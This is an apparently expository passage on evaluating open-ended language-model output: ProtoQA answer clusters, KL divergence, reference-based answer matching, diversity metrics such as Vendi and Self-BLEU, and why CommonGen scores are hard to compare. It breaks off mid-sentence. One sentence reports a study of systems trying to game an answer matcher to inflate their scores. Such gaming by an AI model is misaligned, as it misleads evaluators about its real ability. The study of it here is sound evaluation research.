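Some open questions have few enough right answers that people can list them in advance. The system writes its own answer without seeing any options, so it can't pick the right one by looking for clues in the options alone. The scorer only has to decide whether the answer is on the list, which is much easier than judging whether a whole scene makes sense.

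### Survey answers in clusters

On the American game show *Family Feud*, contestants try to guess how 100 people answered a survey question, and more common answers earn more points. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) based the commonsense benchmark *ProtoQA* on the show. They collected 9,762 of its questions from fan websites as training data and wrote 154 new ones for evaluation, so that no model could have been trained on answers found online. When they asked 100 people what someone usually does before leaving the house for work, 43 mentioned showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast.

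Two experts separately sorted the 100 answers to each new question into clusters of answers with roughly the same meaning, and the team then settled on the final clusters. The system returns a ranked list of answers. A program matches each one to a cluster and awards a point for every person whose answer is in that cluster, but each cluster counts only once.

Suppose 100 people each name something to take to the beach. Of these, 42 say a towel, 26 sunscreen, 16 food or drink, 10 a ball or other game, and 6 a book. A system gives five answers.

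| System's answer, in order | Matching cluster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| towel | towel | 42 |
| sun cream | sunscreen | 26 |
| surfboard | none | 0 |
| sandwiches | food or drink | 16 |
| bath towel | towel, already counted | 0 |

One of ProtoQA's two measures, Max Answers@k, counts the first k answers and divides their points by the highest total that k answers could earn. The first three answers here earn 68 of a possible 84 points, or 81 percent. The other measure, Max Incorrect@k, counts answers until k of them don't match. With k = 1, scoring stops at *surfboard*, the first answer that doesn't match, with 68 of the 100 points earned.

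A surfboard is a sensible thing to take to the beach, but it scores nothing because none of the 100 people mentioned it. Boratko and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to reduce it by collecting many answers. They also dropped any question whose eight largest clusters held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers, so ProtoQA contains only questions whose answers are fairly concentrated.

The program also has to match *sun cream* to *sunscreen*. Boratko and colleagues tried three ways of matching: exact wording, synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and similarity computed with the language model RoBERTa. They compared the results with matches made by people. Precision is the share of the program's matches that were right, and recall is the share of the right matches that it found. The last four columns show Max Answers@10 scores in percent. The human score comes from 30 additional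 people per question.

| Matching method | Precision | Recall | Question-answering model | GPT-2 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 1.00 | 0.47 | 11.0 | 23.2 | 45.9 | 73.3 |
| WordNet | 1.00 | 0.58 | 15.7 | 30.5 | 53.5 | 77.0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.66 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 71.2 | 83.5 |

The question-answering model extracts its answers from Reddit posts. These answers score half as high as plain GPT-2's under exact matching, but the same answers score higher than GPT-2's under RoBERTa matching. Boratko and colleagues recommend WordNet matching, which makes almost no false matches but misses 42 percent of the true ones.

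### Comparing whole distributions

ProtoQA's score depends on the order of the system's answers, but not on how often the system would give each one. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, wanted to measure those frequencies too. They took sentences from CommonGen and asked about a detail each one leaves out: who does it, why, with what, when or where. For example, when asked where someone is putting cheese on a pizza, people might answer a kitchen or a restaurant. The researchers collected 100 human answers to each of 101 such questions.

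The model answers the same question many times, and a program sorts its answers into the human clusters. It then compares the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = sum over all clusters of P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is the share of people's answers in a cluster, and Q is the share of the model's answers in that cluster. D is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

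Suppose 60 people say someone would boil water in a kettle, 30 say a pot and 10 say a pan. A model says *kettle* 97 times, *pot* twice and *pan* once. It ranks the answers in the same order as the people did, so it would get full marks on ProtoQA, but D is 0.75 with natural logarithms. If the model never said *pan*, D would be infinite. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues add one imaginary answer to every cluster before calculating the shares.

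They tested their automatic scorer on sets of answers that mixed human, model and random distributions. They compared its scores with reference values of D, calculated from clusters and matches that people had made or checked. On the new questions, the fully automatic scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.73 with the reference values, compared with about 0.25 for ProtoQA's scorer.

This comparison favours the new method because the standard is itself a KL divergence. People sorted the answers, but nobody judged which set of answers showed better common sense. The result therefore supports using the program in place of human sorters, but it doesn't show that KL divergence is the right measure. The scorer was also designed to detect differences in proportions, but when the researchers changed only the proportions and kept the clusters in the same order, its correlation with the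 standard fell to only 0.19 to 0.25. The correlation for ProtoQA's scorer was close to zero.

On the test questions, the answers of 30 additional people had a divergence of 0.06 from those of the original respondents. The lowest divergence for a model was 0.61, for GPT-3.5 with one worked example, and GPT-4 scored 0.66 without an example. Cheng and colleagues see this as a large gap in common sense, but part of it may be a lack of variety, because they compare many answers from one model with answers from 100 different people. A model that knows several good answers may still give the same one nearly every time.

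Newer models tend to give the same answer even to trivial questions. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers such as the name of a tree. Across 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers on average, compared with 36 percent of people's first answers. *Oak* made up 95 percent of the models' answers for trees and 31 percent of people's, though the models surely know of other trees.

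Matching people's proportions is also not always better. The human answers came from American students around 2004, and 66 percent of them named the United States when asked for a country. The models named it twice in 820 answers. Naming it more often would bring the models closer to the students, but it would not make their answers more sensible.

Training can bring the proportions of a model's answers closer to those of people's answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of ProtoQA. Jo measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. On unseen questions, this distance fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, but the model also lost some of its ability to write creatively.

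### Giving the marker the right answer

Many questions outside everyday life have a single right answer that people can word in different ways. For these questions, Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second language model, the matcher, decides whether a free answer means the same as a known correct one. The model being tested sees only the question. The matcher receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

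The matcher's instructions require the response to contain at least as much information as the reference. The response may be more specific, so *Labrador* matches the reference *dog*, and a number may differ by up to 1 percent. The instructions also tell the matcher not to assess whether the response is correct.

A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether the response is acceptable, which can be as hard as answering the question. A matcher has a reference, so it usually needs only to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit. Matching is not always easier, though. If the task is to draw any network of points that contains a loop, a program can easily check for the loop, but comparing the drawing with a reference network can be much harder.

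To compare the methods, Chandak and colleagues use Scott's pi (π). It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement differently:

chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

Here m is the share of responses marked correct, averaged over the two markers. Suppose a system answers 70 percent of questions correctly and a careless marker approves every answer. The marker agrees with the correct marks 70 percent of the time, but m is 0.85, chance agreement is 0.745 and Scott's π is −0.18. Cohen's kappa would be 0, and π is lower because it also penalizes the marker for approving too many answers.

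The first test used the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers could check answers with fixed rules, so they knew which of Qwen2.5-7B's free responses were right. They measured how well each method agreed with those results.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
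| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without the answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model checking each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the most probable option | 0.07 |

Giving DeepSeek-V3 the answer raised its agreement from 0.72 to 0.98. The much smaller Qwen3 did nearly as well when given the answer.

The figure of 0.26 means that choosing the right option was a poor sign that the model could produce the answer to the same problem, not that the multiple-choice key was wrong. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model chose correctly but its free answer was wrong. Checking each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it was often wrong about which problems the model could solve.

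### The human study

Fixed rules already work for MATH, so Chandak and colleagues also tested matchers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are often in ordinary language. DeepSeek-V3 selected about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions that seemed answerable without their options. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced by subject, and gave 200 to each of four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B). Each model also answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, giving 792 more responses.

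Two of the researchers graded every response independently. On five-point scales, they rated whether the response matched the reference, whether the question was specific enough to answer without options, and whether it had only one right answer. They kept the questions that both considered specific enough and limited to one right answer, leaving 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

On both tests, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Unaided judges agreed with the human grader less, and multiple choice agreed least. More than 80 percent of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

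The human graders also compared responses with the reference, because few people could judge such specialized answers unaided. The study therefore shows that a matcher can replace a person for that comparison. If the reference is wrong, both will usually make the same mistake.

### How far the result extends

Later work confirms the value of the reference answer but is less encouraging about small matchers. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested graders on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar cells, for which they had calculated the right answers from a database.

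| Grader | Kappa with the answer | Kappa without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 |

Even when given the right answer, Qwen3-8B accepted 17 percent of the wrong responses to the solar-cell questions, although it is several times larger than the Qwen3 model that did so well on MATH. This may be because the solar-cell questions have more complicated marking rules, such as exact sets of publications and different tolerances for different kinds of number. A small matcher that works on one test therefore needs checking again on the next.

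Strong models tend to agree with each other and with people when matching free answers to right ones. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three models graded 850 free answers to news questions against reference answers and were unanimous on 94.7 percent. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that the majority vote of three models matched human labels on about 95 percent of 200 responses. Neither percentage is corrected for chance agreement.

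Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a system could raise its score by gaming the matcher. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. They found that simple attempts generally failed, though one small matcher gave inflated scores, and they left stronger attempts for future work.

The biggest drawback is that filtering removes many questions. If the 800 sampled MMLU-Pro questions are typical, only about 28 percent of the full test would remain after both rounds. GPQA-Diamond lost 36 percent of its questions. The remaining MMLU-Pro questions lean towards science and engineering, with far fewer from law, psychology and history, so a system's score on them is not equivalent to a score on the original test.

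Questions about everyday knowledge, which none of these benchmarks tests, less often have a single right answer. If CommonsenseQA's river question came without its options, a system could reasonably answer *a viewing platform* or *the deck of a boat*, and a matcher with only *bridge* would reject both. A list of several references would help, but only if it is complete and up to date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a correct answer that a grader marked wrong because the reference list was out of date.

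*MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into factual and open ones before marking the responses. For factual questions, a program extracts key points from the reference answer and checks the responses for them. Key points are of little use for marking responses to an open question, such as a request for a joke, so a language model ranks those responses instead. On two Chinese datasets, the resulting rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.45 and 0.56 with human rankings, slightly higher than the 0.41 and 0.55 obtained when a model simply ranked all the responses.

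### Why a CommonGen sentence can't be marked this way

Under Chandak and colleagues' rule, a matcher can reject good CommonGen sentences, even ones written by people. Suppose the reference is "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" and a system writes "A girl throws a frisbee and her dog catches it." The system's sentence is just as good, but it fails because it has no boy. Another human reference, "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee," fails for the same reason. If that sentence is the reference instead, the one about the boy fails because the dog doesn't leap.

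A looser rule could accept any sentence in which someone throws a frisbee and a dog catches it. It would still reject "Two friends throw a frisbee while their dog tries to catch its tail," which uses all four required words and describes an ordinary scene.

Cheng and colleagues could list the answers to their questions because each question was about only one detail of a CommonGen sentence. They first sorted the answers to 50 questions by hand, and no question had more than eight clusters of answers. A whole sentence combines several such details, so there are soon too many acceptable combinations to list.

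## Measuring variety across several sentences

A concept-set usually fits more than one ordinary scene. Given *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, a model could write about a girl and her dog, a contest for trained dogs, or two friends whose game a dog interrupts. If it writes about the girl and her dog every time, each sentence may still be judged better than a human one, and the model scores as well as one that writes about all three scenes. Researchers can see the difference only when they collect several sentences for the same words.

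A multiple-choice test can't measure variety because each question has one option marked correct, so a model that changes its answer from run to run is wrong some of the time. Open-ended tests could measure variety but seldom do. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences in *NoveltyBench* and found that over 90 percent evaluate a single output per prompt.

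### Four measures

Measures of variety compare a system's sentences with each other, so they need no references.

Self-BLEU scores each sentence in a set with BLEU, using the other sentences as references, then averages the results. A set of identical sentences scores 1, and a lower score means more variety. Self-BLEU-3 counts sequences of up to three words.

Distinct-n is the share of n-grams that are different from each other:

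distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

"A dog catches a frisbee" and "A dog catches a ball" contain eight bigrams in all, but only five different ones, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or about 0.63. A higher score means more variety.

Average embedding similarity measures how close the sentences are in meaning. A model such as SentenceBERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the metric is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings. A lower average means more variety.

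The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many completely different items a set is worth. A program puts the similarities of all n sentences into an n × n table, divides each entry by n and calculates the table's eigenvalues. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and show how evenly the sentences spread over independent directions of meaning. The score is

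V = e^(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

where λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues. V is 1 if all the sentences are identical and n if they have nothing in common, so a higher score means more variety. For two sentences with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and V is 1.38.

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to avoid two weaknesses of average similarity. One is that the average barely changes once a set is fairly varied. If a model's sentences divide evenly among m unrelated scenes, two randomly chosen sentences describe different scenes with probability 1 − 1/m. Going from four scenes to eight raises this probability only from 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles from 4 to 8.

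The average can also miss repetition. Suppose two sentences have a similarity of 1 if they share both the thrower and the place, 0.5 if they share one of these and 0 if they share neither. One system writes two sentences about a girl in a park and two about a boy on a beach. Another writes one sentence for each of the four combinations of thrower and place. The average similarity is 1/3 for both systems, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

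Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, added a setting called the order, q:

V_q = (λ₁^q + λ₂^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.60 at order 0.5 and 1.11 at infinite order. They recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring variety, because these are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

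### Testing the measures

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared twelve diversity measures on CommonGen, seven based on n-grams and five on embeddings. One of their examples has two sets of four sentences for the concepts *walk*, *dog*, *take*, *park* and *couple*. In the first set, the couple walk their dog, the couple walk without it, the couple take it out every evening, and the dog enjoys its walk. In the second, all four sentences describe the couple walking their dog in the park, in different words.

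| Measure (higher = more varied) | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU-3 | 0.486 | 0.593 |
| Vendi score on embeddings, order 0.5 | 2.689 | 1.916 |

Self-BLEU ranks the repetitive set as more varied because the sentences in that set differ in word order. One of them begins "In the park, a walk is taken", and only two of its 13 three-word sequences appear in the other three sentences. Embeddings depend less on word order, so they reflect the shared meaning better.

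For the full test, Zhang and colleagues had three language models write four sentences for each of CommonGen's 1,497 test sets. They then made less varied versions by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others. They also made three kinds of bad set: nonsense written by the models, sentences with their nouns and pronouns shuffled, and sentences with all their words shuffled.

GPT-4o rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5. The researchers paired sets for the same concepts and counted how often each measure also gave the higher score to the set GPT-4o had rated higher. They dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point, and compared good sets only with good ones and bad sets only with bad ones. The table shows some of these percentages for GPT-4 Turbo's sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

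| Measure | All pairs | Good sets | Bad sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 48.4 | 73.5 | 27.6 |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| Average embedding similarity | 76.9 | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| Chamfer distance | 80.6 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Vendi score on embeddings, order 0.5 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 81.1 |

(Chamfer distance is based on how far each sentence is from its nearest neighbour in meaning.)

Self-BLEU's overall figure of 48 percent, about what guessing would give, averages two very different results. On good sets, self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o nearly three-quarters of the time, slightly more often than average embedding similarity did. On bad sets, it usually gave the opposite answer. The figures imply that about 55 percent of the pairs were bad sets, and a different mix would have changed the overall result. On explanations from ComVE, the best embedding measure and self-BLEU-3 were nearly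 equal, at 77.4 and 77.3 percent. The choice of measure therefore matters less for a system that writes sensible sentences than the overall figures suggest, though the Vendi score still did better than self-BLEU on good CommonGen sets from all three models.

### Checking the rater

Zhang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more varied. It picked the second set in 87 percent of pairs, even though they had randomized the order. They then kept both sets in the same prompt but had GPT-4o score each one separately, repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

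To check these ratings, five people with linguistic training chose the more varied set in 70 pairs. On average, their choices matched GPT-4o's 80.6 percent of the time. If the more varied set comes first half the time, a rater that picks the second set in 87 percent of pairs can be right in at most 63 percent, so the higher agreement suggests that scoring removed much of the bias towards the second set.

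The annotators' agreement was only 0.45 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. With the two options chosen about equally often, this means that two annotators typically agreed on roughly 73 percent of pairs. GPT-4o therefore matched individual annotators more often than they matched each other, probably because it usually made the same choice as the majority.

Validating the measures this way is still partly circular. The study shows which measures agree with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was compared with people on only the 70 pairs. If a measure and a person each agreed with GPT-4o on about 81 percent of the same pairs, they could agree with each other on as few as 61 percent, or on nearly all of them if they both differed from GPT-4o on the same ones. Comparing the measures directly with the annotators' choices would show how often they agree.

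All 70 pairs also came from good sets, while self-BLEU failed on bad sets. GPT-4o's instructions specified variety "without compromising realism and commonsense", so its ratings of nonsense partly reflect that definition.

Yu and colleagues did without a rater by using pairs of prompts in which one clearly has more correct answers. A good measure should score a model's answers to "Name a river" as more varied than its answers to "Name a river in Brazil". They tested several measures on 9,300 such pairs with five small models. One of the two best measures uses the eigenvalues of sentence embeddings, as the Vendi score does, and ordered between 59 and 75 percent of the pairs correctly, depending on the model. Some of the errors may come from the models, since no measure can detect extra variety if a model names the same river every time.

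### Why nonsense can look varied

Sensible sentences about the same four words have to be somewhat alike, because only certain combinations occur in ordinary life, but nonsense can combine the words in any way. For the frisbee concepts, GPT-4 Turbo's nonsense included a frisbee that throws the dog into the sky and a dog that throws a party. These sentences describe very different things, so their embeddings are far apart.

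The table shows average scores for GPT-4 Turbo's sentences. The first two measures are subtracted from 1 and multiplied by 100, so a higher score means more variety in every column.

| Set of four sentences | Self-BLEU-3 | Average embedding similarity | Vendi score, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 26.8 | 2.01 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other | 63.3 | 17.5 | 1.55 |
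| Nonsense | 81.0 | 42.0 | 2.63 |
| All words shuffled | 96.8 | 27.6 | 2.04 |

Shuffling breaks up shared phrases, which brings the scores in the self-BLEU column close to their maximum. The embedding measures hardly change when the words are shuffled, but they rise sharply for nonsense. They agreed with GPT-4o 81 percent of the time on bad sets, but the researchers never paired a bad set with a good one, so a measure could do well on that test and still rate nonsense as more varied than sensible sentences.

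The same thing happens when a model makes mistakes without being asked to. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study, training Llama-3.1-8B on CommonGen's captions made its ComVE answers much worse but raised their embedding variety from 29.8 to 44.9, on the same scale as in the table. The irrelevant details the model invented probably made its answers less alike.

### The trade-off between quality and variety

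The 2026 study also measured both qualities on CommonGen for eleven models. Each cell below gives the win-or-tie rate against human sentences, then the embedding variety.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on captions | Trained on CommonSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0 / 49.7 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 31.1 / 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 / 35.1 | 31.7 / 30.7 | 47.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42.9 / 16.3 | 32.5 / 31.2 | 48.4 / 33.7 |
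| Gemma-3-12B | 43.2 / 13.6 | 35.9 / 28.7 | 51.1 / 31.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.9 / 14.7 | 40.3 / 28.1 | 53.6 / 30.7 |

Without extra training, the models that wrote better sentences also wrote more uniform ones. The correlation between quality and variety across all eleven models is −0.86. The smallest Llama had the most variety and the lowest quality, and only 64 percent of its sentences used all the concepts. At the other extreme, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote four sentences for *ball*, *throw*, *pitcher* and *batter*. Three were identical, saying that the pitcher threw the ball to the batter during the baseball game, and the fourth differed only in tense.

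Training on captions doubled the variety of some models' sentences but lowered their quality. Training on CommonSyn, the dataset that a language model wrote, raised the win-or-tie rate of all eleven models. Variety rose for eight and fell for the three Llamas, whose earlier variety came with many failed sentences. A model can therefore improve in both quality and variety, although the better models still wrote less varied sentences than the others after training.

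CommonSyn's advantage over the captions depends on the measure. It produced more embedding variety in all eleven models, but the captions did better on self-BLEU-4 in eight, CommonSyn did better in two, and they tied in one. The researchers chose CommonSyn's sentences using average embedding similarity, calculated with the same embedding model they used for evaluation, so the embedding results probably favour it.

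The method of generating the training data also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win-or-tie rate of 53.1 percent and a variety score of 24.6 when trained on sentences that a language model wrote one at a time. Training it on sentences written four to a response lowered the win-or-tie rate to 44.6 percent but raised variety to 36.3. Seeing its earlier sentences probably helped the language model avoid repeating them.

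One way to balance quality and variety is to give credit only for good sentences that add something new. *NoveltyBench* assumes that a user reads the first answer, then asks for another with probability p each time. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise, the score for k answers is

utility = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p^k) × sum over all answers of p^(i − 1) × newᵢ × uᵢ

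Suppose p is 0.8 and a system gives four answers, each worth 8 out of 10. If all four are different, the system scores 8. If they are all the same, only the first counts and the system scores 2.7. This method penalizes both repetition and varied nonsense, if the quality scores are sound.

### Do language models keep writing the same thing?

*NoveltyBench* contains 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. The researchers sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models. To group answers that would give a user essentially the same thing, they used a classifier trained on 1,000 pairs they had labelled by hand. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74, but its utility was 2.81 out of 10, lower than GPT-4o's 3.27.

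Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper. This compares eight people with one model, and the researchers acknowledge that a single person would probably repeat the same answer too.

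When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models they tested gave answers roughly as varied as the people's.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, report that different models also give similar answers. They sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open questions from real users. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

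These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same question normally are. Jiang and colleagues give a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but they call it a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. To find a fairer comparison in the same data, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

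Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of all same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had a language model label them. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent and weavers in 13.6 percent, and the rest were many rarer comparisons. The metaphors therefore did not form two groups, but rivers dominated even more than that description implied. Among the newer models, answers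 from the same model also had an average similarity of 0.805, so this kind of sameness persisted.

Nobody knows how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Such a baseline matters even more for CommonGen, because every sentence for a concept-set has to contain the same words. The original GPT-4 Turbo sentences in the 2025 study had an average similarity of about 0.73, and the required words must account for some of that similarity. CommonGen already has several human sentences for each test concept-set, collected before chatbots were common. Researchers could apply the same measures to them to see how much people's sentences vary when they have to use the same words.

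## When scores of different systems can be compared

Two scores are comparable when any difference between them must come from the systems or from chance. Everything else that affects the score has to be the same: the concept-sets, the references, the scoring formula, the marker, and the conditions under which the systems wrote.

What counts as the system depends on the question. A company that wants to buy a system for writing captions can compare whole packages of model, fine-tuning and prompt. A researcher who wants to know which of two models has more everyday knowledge has to give both the same training and prompt, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect differences in training or prompts.

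Published CommonGen scores are hard to compare. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has 19 separate tables for CommonGen. One lists a best "win-tie score" of 53.6 and another a best "accuracy" of 67.34, but both figures measure how often GPT-4o judged a system's sentences to be at least as good as human ones. In a third table, the best METEOR score is 38.79, exactly the score Lin and colleagues report for people.

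### Several tests with one name

The full CommonGen test has 1,497 concept-sets and CommonGen-Lite has 400. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on CommonGen and cites the original paper, but it describes a dataset of 400 tasks, so it presumably used the lite version. A reader could easily compare its results with scores on the full test by mistake.

The lite version and the full test have a similar mix of set sizes. Sakai and colleagues found 192 four-concept sets in the lite version. The other 208 sets, or 52 percent, have five concepts, compared with 50 percent in the full test. The lite sets could still be harder. AllenAI doesn't explain on the dataset's page how it chose them, but the name of the data file contains the word "hard".

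*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes test examples with three to five concepts. The official test has no three-concept sets, but they make up about half of the development set. If the researchers used development examples, their model had fewer words to fit into each sentence than the official test requires. They also scored the sentences only by BLEU, so their results can't be ranked on a leaderboard that uses SPICE or a judge's verdicts.

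Comparing scores from different reference versions can reverse a ranking. On version 1.1 of Lin and colleagues' leaderboard, RE-T5 has a SPICE score of 31.08 and KG-BART has 29.63. KG-BART's score on version 1.0 is 32.70, which would put it ahead of RE-T5 if the versions were mixed.

Studies also use different formulas. Coverage may be the average share of concepts used in one study and the share of sentences that use all the concepts in another. The overall score can be calculated with or without a part-of-speech check. Zhang and colleagues leave it out and report 52.5 for Gemma-3-27B after training on CommonSyn, 7.4 points above GPT-4's 45.11 on the leaderboard, which includes the check. GPT-4 would score 49.1 (0.9744 × 0.5044) under their formula, which cuts Gemma's lead by more than half. The rest of the lead could come from the use of different models as judges.

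### How the systems wrote their sentences

Most systems on the older SPICE leaderboard were trained on CommonGen, while those on the newer one received a prompt with two worked examples. Such training can raise scores considerably. Gemma-3-27B's win-or-tie rate rose from 31.9 to 53.6 percent after training on CommonSyn, a set of about 83,000 sentences written for this kind of task. Lyu and colleagues report 53.02 percent for GPT-4o with only a prompt, so the two models look equally good even though only Gemma had the extra training.

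Even the same model can get very different scores. Both studies tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct without extra training and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Win-or-tie rate | 26.38% | 42.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 2 | 0 |
| What the prompt asks for | A short, simple sentence about a common scene | One coherent sentence |
| Judge's rule on parts of speech | Yes | No |

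A gap of 16.5 points is too large to be chance. The worked examples are an unlikely cause, because they would normally help, as they did for GPT-3.5. The answer format may have mattered. In the examples Lyu and colleagues print, the Qwen models write out their reasoning before answering, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained and prompted their models to give just a sentence. The judges' rules and possibly the test items also differed, so we can't tell from the two papers which difference lowered the score.

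Similarly, Mixtral-8x7B used all the concepts in 84.11 percent of its sentences on the judged leaderboard, but its coverage was about 74.5 percent when Sakai and colleagues gave it ordinary CommonGen instructions, with no request about order. Their score should have been higher, because all their sets had only four concepts and their stated definition gives credit for using some of the words. But they provided no worked examples and averaged the results of six instructions. They also ran the open models in 4-bit form, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. They cite research that found this does little harm, but comparing the two studies can't test that.

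Decoding settings determine how a model turns its probabilities into a sentence. Lin and colleagues used beam search, keeping the five best partial sentences at each step. Sakai and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the proprietary models they tested, such as GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1.0, which lets the model sometimes choose less probable words. The sentences and the score then vary between runs, so a single run is less informative.

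Sentence length depends on the instructions as well as the model. AllenAI's prompt asks for a short and simple sentence, which is also what its judge prefers. Zhang and colleagues kept the judge's preference for short sentences but left the request out of the prompt, so an untrained model could lose a comparison for writing a long sentence when it hadn't been asked for a short one.

### The judge and its version

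AllenAI used GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, while Zhang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4o. A direct test of whether the two judges' scores are comparable would have both mark the same CommonGen sentences, but the nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that use software tools, had three judges score the same 1,000 tasks for every system. The average pass rate was 65.4 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, 63.9 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3 with GPT-5.4. Each system's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge. The top three systems on the judged CommonGen leaderboard have win-or-tie rates within one point of each other, so a similar change of judge could easily reorder them.

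Judges can also apply the same scale differently. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), three language models rated written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the strictest and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient. Strictness matters less in CommonGen, where the judge compares two sentences and is presumably equally strict with both. But judges may differ in how heavily they penalize length and how readily they call a tie, and every tie counts as a success for the system.

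The name of a judge or system should include its version. The leaderboard identifies two dated versions of GPT-4 but lists the third OpenAI model only as "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name that OpenAI has used for several versions.

### How much of a difference is chance

A win-or-tie rate would change somewhat if the test contained other concept-sets. With 900 independent comparisons and a rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin is

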